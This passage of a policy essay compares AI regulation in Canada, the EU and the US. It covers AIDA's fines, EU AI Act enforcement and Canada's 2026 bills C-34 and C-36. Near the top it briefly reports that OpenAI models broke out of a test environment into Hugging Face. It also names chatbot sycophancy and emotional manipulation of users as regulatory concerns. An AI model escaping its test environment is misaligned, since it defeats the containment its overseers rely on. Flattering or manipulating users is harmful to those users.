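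Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

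In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of enforcement. In November, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these accounts reports a fine,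 but four months is a short time for a case of this kind. The Office is active, but it is not yet clear whether it will penalise a large company.

### The United States

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, gave nobody the power to make the Toronto company change its tool. The US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST after the order, worked with developers by agreement and could not impose binding rules.

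An American applicant would have had to rely on older discrimination law, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the courts enforce. This approach needs no new regulator, but the law mostly deals with discrimination after it has happened. The Canadian and European rules also try to make companies look for it before they sell a system.

### What a breach could cost

AIDA's maximum fine depended on which of two groups an offence belonged to and which of two types of criminal procedure was used. One of these, summary conviction, was meant for less serious cases. The first group of offences covered breaches of the main duties. The second covered more serious conduct, such as using personal information known to come from a crime, or recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm. The fines are unchanged in the version of the bill that Austin and colleagues merged with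 the 2023 amendments.

The table compares them with the fines in the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*. In each case the maximum for a large company is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide revenue. The last column applies the rules to a company with C$2 billion in revenue.

| Breach | Legal maximum | Company with C$2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA, main duties, on indictment | C$10 million or 3% | C$60 million |
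| AIDA, main duties, summary conviction | C$5 million or 2% | C$40 million |
| AIDA, more serious offences, on indictment | C$25 million or 5% | C$100 million |
| AIDA, more serious offences, summary conviction | C$20 million or 4% | C$80 million |
| AIDA, administrative monetary penalties | Left to regulations | Unknown |
| EU, prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | C$140 million |
| EU, most other duties, including high-risk | €15 million or 3% | C$60 million |
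| EU, misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | C$20 million |

The percentage gives the higher figure in every EU row unless a euro costs more than C$2.67. The two laws therefore had the same maximum fine, C$60 million, for an ordinary breach of the rules on a hiring tool.

The EU caps fines for small and medium-sized businesses at the lower of the two figures, while AIDA used the higher figure for companies of every size. If the Toronto company had C$5 million in annual revenue, its maximum EU fine for breaking the high-risk rules would be C$150,000. Its maximum under AIDA would have been C$10 million, or two years' revenue. A court would have been very unlikely to impose that on a start-up for an honest mistake, and a company that had taken due care had a complete defence to a charge of breaching the main duties. Still, AIDA was potentially much harsher on small companies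 than the EU law, which people often describe as the stricter one.

AIDA's fines in the table would have required a criminal conviction in court. An individual convicted of one of the more serious offences could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day. EU authorities can generally fine a company directly, although some countries leave this to their courts. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies it supervises directly, for example if they refuse an inspection. The omnibus caps these penalties at 5% of average daily turnover, or about C$274,000 a day for the company with C$2 billion in revenue.

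Canada's Act would have allowed administrative monetary penalties without a prosecution, but it left the amounts, the appeals process and the choice of who would impose them to regulations. Scassa warns that such gaps can last. Parliament passed an anti-spam law in 2010 that included a right to sue, and twelve years later the government had still not written the regulations needed to bring that right into effect.

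### What a rejected applicant could do

AIDA gave rejected applicants no way to complain to the minister or the AI and Data Commissioner. Scassa notes that they might have had a claim under human rights or privacy law, or could have sued, but proving that an algorithm caused a particular rejection is difficult and expensive. The 2023 amendments did not add a complaints process. They required operators to collect feedback from "users", which here probably meant the recruiters. They also allowed the Canadian Human Rights Commission to pass relevant information to the Commissioner, who might have learned of a complaint that way.

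When Scassa wrote, the EU draft gave individuals no rights they could enforce either. The final Act added two, including the right under Article 85 to complain to a market surveillance authority if a person has grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act. Gao reports that the Commission has opened an online tool for complaints about companies under the AI Office's sole authority, along with separate channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on general-purpose models. A complaint can lead to an investigation, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to compensation.

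Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a rejected job applicant could ask the employer what part a CV-ranking tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right is probably of little use until the high-risk rules apply.

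## What the comparisons recommended and what Canada did after the bill died

AIDA died in January 2025, leaving Canada without a general AI law. Some of the lawyers and scholars who had studied the bill wanted a better version, while others thought a country of Canada's size should not write a general AI law at all.

### The competing recommendations

Scassa and Blair Attard-Frost, a researcher on AI governance, wanted the government to start again with real consultation. Of the 253 stakeholders the government consulted about AIDA, 216 (85%) were business groups, although the bill was partly meant to protect job applicants, borrowers and other people who would never buy an AI system. With broader consultation, the government might have heard about the problem of harm to groups before drafting the bill instead of afterward. But a government that consults widely still chooses the questions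 and decides what to do with the answers. Ottawa's next AI consultation, in 2025, drew more than 11,000 responses and did not lead to a general AI law.

The law firm McInnes Cooper recommended closer alignment with Canada's trading partners, which had also been one of AIDA's aims. Alignment appeals to companies that sell in several countries because they would rather test and document a product once. By 2026, though, the United States was trying to stop states from regulating AI, while the EU had kept its Act. Canada could align with one of them or with whatever the two still had in common, which may not be much beyond technical standards.

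Stevenson and da Mota take the trade argument further in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI. They say Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow Canadian rules, so another general law would mostly add costs for domestic firms, 85% of which have fewer than ten employees. They want Canada to broker agreements between countries instead. One country could accept another's conformity assessments, for example, or several could run a joint sandbox where a company tests its system against all their rules at once. They would keep domestic law for matters where Canada's situation is distinctive, such as online harms, Indigenous data rights, French-language obligations and federally regulated sectors like banking.

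Some of their evidence is weak. They point out that only a third of the high-potential start-ups that Canadians launched in 2024 kept their headquarters in Canada, and they connect this with the cost of complying with many countries' rules. But Canada had no AI law in 2024, and a company that sells in Europe must follow the EU Act even if it moves to California. They also describe the EU Act as fully in force, although its high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027. Mutual recognition would save the Toronto company very little on its CV-ranking tool, because the EU lets the vendor do that assessment itself. The bigger problem is that coordination mainly helps exporters and does nothing for an applicant who loses a job because of a tool that isn't sold abroad.

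Ishaque, Aidid and Zadeh, writing in *NEJM AI* in 2025, used health care to argue for regulating AI by sector. The main advantage is expertise, such as Health Canada's in medical devices. *Finding the balance*, a March 2026 paper from the law firm Osler, makes a similar argument for the federal bank regulator and Transport Canada, which know their industries and already deal with the companies in them. But sectoral regulation works badly where no sectoral regulator exists. For example, no federal agency reviews hiring software the way Health Canada reviews devices. No single regulator would fully cover a general chatbot that answers medical questions and ranks CVs, although several would cover part of it.

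Osler's wider concern was the EU's compliance burden. It called the EU Act "operationally onerous" and worried that similar rules would push investment towards the United States. It gave no figure for the cost, and when it wrote, companies did not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. It advised enforcing existing laws on discrimination, privacy and product liability first, and then filling specific gaps. It also suggested a "harm-based backstop law" that would ban some uses of AI and let the government add restrictions by regulation as new harms appeared.

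Enforcing existing law first is sensible, although a rejected applicant still has to find out that an algorithm was involved and prove what it did. The backstop is a stranger proposal, because a short statute that cabinet fills in later is close to what the government introduced in June 2022. Scassa's complaint about a "blank cheque" would apply to much of it. The backstop would also apply mainly after significant harm had emerged.

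### A new minister and a new strategy

After the April 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. That September, Solomon launched a 30-day consultation on a new AI strategy and convened a task force of experts. The industry department, ISED, later counted more than 11,300 responses from workers, students and companies, and 32 reports from the task force's 28 members.

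This consultation was much broader than the one on AIDA, but most of it was about growth. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a discussion paper from July 2026, lists the topics as faster and safer adoption, investment, infrastructure, skills and public trust. The consultation invited views on what the law should forbid or require only under safer adoption and public trust.

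The strategy, *AI for All*, followed on 4 June 2026. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) presents safety largely as a way to get people to use AI. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and it cites a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. It acknowledges that AI will make consequential decisions in hiring, lending and health care, but its protective measures do not include a general law on high-risk uses. They do include new privacy and online safety laws, C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a certification programme for trustworthy products and work on watermarking AI-generated content.

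By July, Parliament had passed two narrower bills. ISED describes C-16 as a measure against sexual deepfakes made without consent and C-25 as a measure against AI-enabled misinformation in elections. AIDA had no specific rules on either subject.

### Bill C-34 and chatbots

The Parliament of Canada's *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) records the introduction of the Safe Social Media Act on 10 June 2026. The bill is best known for its planned ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but it also regulates chatbots. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot companies would have a "duty to act responsibly", which has three parts. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) gives the details:

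- **Harmful content.** The company must take adequate measures against the risk that its chatbot will communicate any of seven kinds of content, such as material that incites violence or induces a child to self-harm.
- **Emergencies.** If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available.
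- **Harmful behaviour.** The company must reduce the risk that the chatbot will pose as a human or a licensed professional, encourage self-harm or violence, or manipulate users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people.

Companies would also have to publish digital safety plans, including their risk assessments and the results of their safety measures.

The definition of a chatbot service is fairly narrow. The system must be publicly accessible, converse in a human-like way, produce responses its developers have not fully determined, and be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship over several interactions. Even then, the duties apply only if the service has more users than a threshold set by regulation, or if cabinet designates it.

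In its March paper, Osler warned the government not to treat online safety and AI regulation as interchangeable. It was responding to the debate after the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which some people wanted AI companies to report dangerous users. The government included chatbots in an online safety bill anyway, but the bill has no general reporting requirement. It requires a company's safety plan to describe the company's criteria for notifying the police, "if any".

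Two AI safety advocates welcomed the chatbot rules as a first step, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada said how well the rules worked would depend heavily on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, wanted more on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

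The details are mostly missing, as they were from AIDA in 2022. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that one MP defended leaving dozens of issues to regulations by saying that the alternative was a 1,500-page bill. Geist, a law professor and critic of the bill, finds that implausible. A Conservative MP told the House that, by the government's estimates, the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start making rules.

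After the October debate, the bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee. On 5 December 2026, the committee had one day of public testimony left, and amendments were due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). C-34 has a better chance of passing than AIDA had because the government has a majority, but chatbot companies don't have any duties under it yet.

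### The privacy bill and the new regulator

Solomon tabled Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June 2026. It revives the subject of the other two parts of Bill C-27, and Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* calls it the third attempt in six years to modernise the private-sector privacy law. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that the bill contains no standalone AI statute. The Government of Canada (2026) says in its news release that organisations would have to be transparent about using automated decision-making for significant decisions about individuals.

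That sounds useful for someone rejected by the CV-ranking tool, but it may not reach many job applicants. The current federal privacy law covers applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks, and the new law would leave the same gap if it kept that scope. Ontario has partly filled the gap by requiring employers, since 1 January 2026, to disclose when they use AI to screen or assess applicants. Neither measure would require the tool's seller to mitigate the risk of biased output before selling it, as AIDA's 2023 amendments would have.

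Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that in September, C-36 was still waiting for the fall session. Even if the bill passes soon, it is not expected to take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

The same regulator would enforce both bills. C-34 creates a Digital Safety Commission, and C-36 would add data protection to its work and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. In September, Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). Under both bills, the maximum administrative penalty is the higher of C$10 million and 3% of global revenue. A company would need revenue of about C$33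 billion to face a penalty of C$1 billion, so Solomon's remark applies only to the largest technology companies. Offences carry higher fines, up to 5% of revenue.

C-34 would allow an administrative penalty of up to C$60 million for a chatbot company with C$2 billion in revenue. AIDA's maximum fine for breaching its main duties would have been the same for that company, but would have required a criminal conviction.

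The Commission would have more independent power than AIDA's commissioner. It could investigate companies, order them to comply and penalise them without leaving the remedy to a minister. Unlike AIDA, C-34 would also let people make submissions to the regulator, for example about a chatbot's harmful behaviour.

The Commission's independence is less certain. The government calls it an "arm's-length" body and C-34 gives it a separate statute, which both suggest an enforcer outside ISED. But OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign page by a digital rights group, says that cabinet would appoint the Commission and that it would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. If so, Scassa's objection to AIDA would still partly apply. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler reports that the group asked the heritage committee in November to strengthen the Commission's independence.

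A separate commission could be an improvement on AIDA but a step backwards for privacy. Chatbots have no regulator for it to replace, and it would be more independent than the official inside the industry department that AIDA proposed. For privacy, it would take over private-sector enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner, whose office is already independent of the government.

### Which parts of AIDA returned

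The table matches the main parts of AIDA, including the 2023 amendments, with the measures of 2026.

| Part of AIDA | Closest measure in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that could pass for human must identify itself | C-34's duty to reduce the risk of chatbots posing as human | Covers only regulated chatbot services |
| AI and Data Commissioner inside ISED | Digital Safety Commission | Can issue orders itself; apparently outside ISED |
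| Suppliers of general-purpose systems help the public identify AI output | C-34's labelling duty for social media | Moves the duty from the AI's maker to the platform |
| Social media ranking as a high-impact use | C-34's safety plans for social media | Regulates the service, whether or not it uses AI |
| Employment and other high-impact decisions | C-36's transparency about automated decisions | Requires openness, not a general duty to test for bias |
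| Reports of serious harm | A topic in the transparency consultation | No duty proposed yet |
| General high-impact category | None | Dropped |
| Assessment of general-purpose systems before release | None | Dropped |

The first row shows how much narrower the new rules are. ISED's discussion paper describes a Toronto man who tried to sell his car back to a dealership in May 2026. He negotiated by text with "Quinn", who offered $27,162.79 and arranged a meeting. A salesperson then called to say Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was a mistake and the dealership would pay at most $20,000. The dealership honoured the offer after the man went to the media.

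The 2023 amendments would have required Quinn to identify itself as AI, because a customer could easily mistake it for a person. The EU Act has a similar rule for systems that interact directly with people, unless the use of AI is obvious. C-34 probably would not cover Quinn, because a dealership's sales bot is unlikely to have enough users and may not be able to simulate a lasting relationship.

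According to ISED, C-34's labelling duty would apply to social media companies that carry synthetic images and recordings, but would create no obligations for those who build or deploy the systems that generate them. A voluntary code from 2023 recommends that developers provide a free way to detect their systems' output, and AIDA's amendments would have made something similar compulsory. A platform can label a fake video more easily if the system that generated it also marked it, so leaving out a duty on developers makes the platform's duty harder to carry out.

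ISED's consultation on AI transparency, which ran from 23 July to 23 September 2026, could fill some of these gaps (Government of Canada, 2026). It covered AI-generated content, telling people when they are dealing with AI, information about AI systems, serious incidents, and ways to track AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. AIDA had rules on the first four but none specifically for agents.

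ISED has not committed to legislating. It states in its paper that the strategy "does not predetermine the outcomes", and the law firm Miller Thomson lists possible results ranging from new law to voluntary codes and literacy programmes. ISED has promised a report on the responses. It is now asking open questions about several of AIDA's duties without a bill, which is how Scassa thought the government should have begun.

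None of the 2026 measures replaces the high-impact category. A company can still sell a hiring tool in most of Canada without first assessing its risks under an AI law, though human rights law prohibits discrimination whether or not an employer uses AI. Developers of general-purpose systems also have no federal duty to assess them before release. C-34 would require some chatbot operators to assess the risks of harmful content and behaviour, but it covers far fewer risks and applies to the chatbot service, not to every general-purpose system.

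### Whether Canada offers a third model

*A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, a Just Security essay about the 2026 strategy, presents Canada and Japan as a middle way between the EU's regulation and the American market approach. It argues that the amount of regulation matters less than whether the government's own power over AI follows public rules that people can challenge. By that test, it groups Canada with the EU. It places the United States at the opposite end because the executive branch has used procurement and export controls against the AI company Anthropic at its own discretion.

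The distinction is useful because a country can have few AI laws and still put heavy pressure on AI companies, which a count of statutes would miss. The essay's case for Canada is much weaker. It relies mainly on the Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions, which requires federal departments to assess their systems, notify people and explain decisions. That directive is older than AIDA, so it cannot show that Canada found a new model after AIDA failed. The directive also binds only the government. The essay acknowledges this and notes that American agencies must also follow risk-management rules for their own AI.

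The essay says that Canada has no designated oversight authority for private companies and relies on voluntary compliance. It mentions planned "targeted legislation" but does not name C-34 or C-36, which would create an authority with binding powers. Those bills are better evidence for a third model than the directive is. If both pass, Canada will regulate chatbots, social media and personal data by statute and leave most other uses of AI to older laws. That would differ from the EU's general Act and from the US federal government's reliance on executive orders, but it would be fairly similar to what some American states already do. California and New York, for example, require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

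C-34 also does poorly on the essay's own test. Geist points out that the bill sets no criteria or timeline for exempting a social media service from the ban on under-16 accounts. The Commission may exempt a service with "adequate safeguards", but the Commission does not exist yet and may not be ready when the ban begins. Companies would then have to comply before learning what standard they must meet for an exemption. This is closer to the discretion that the essay criticises in Washington than to the published rules it admires in Ottawa.
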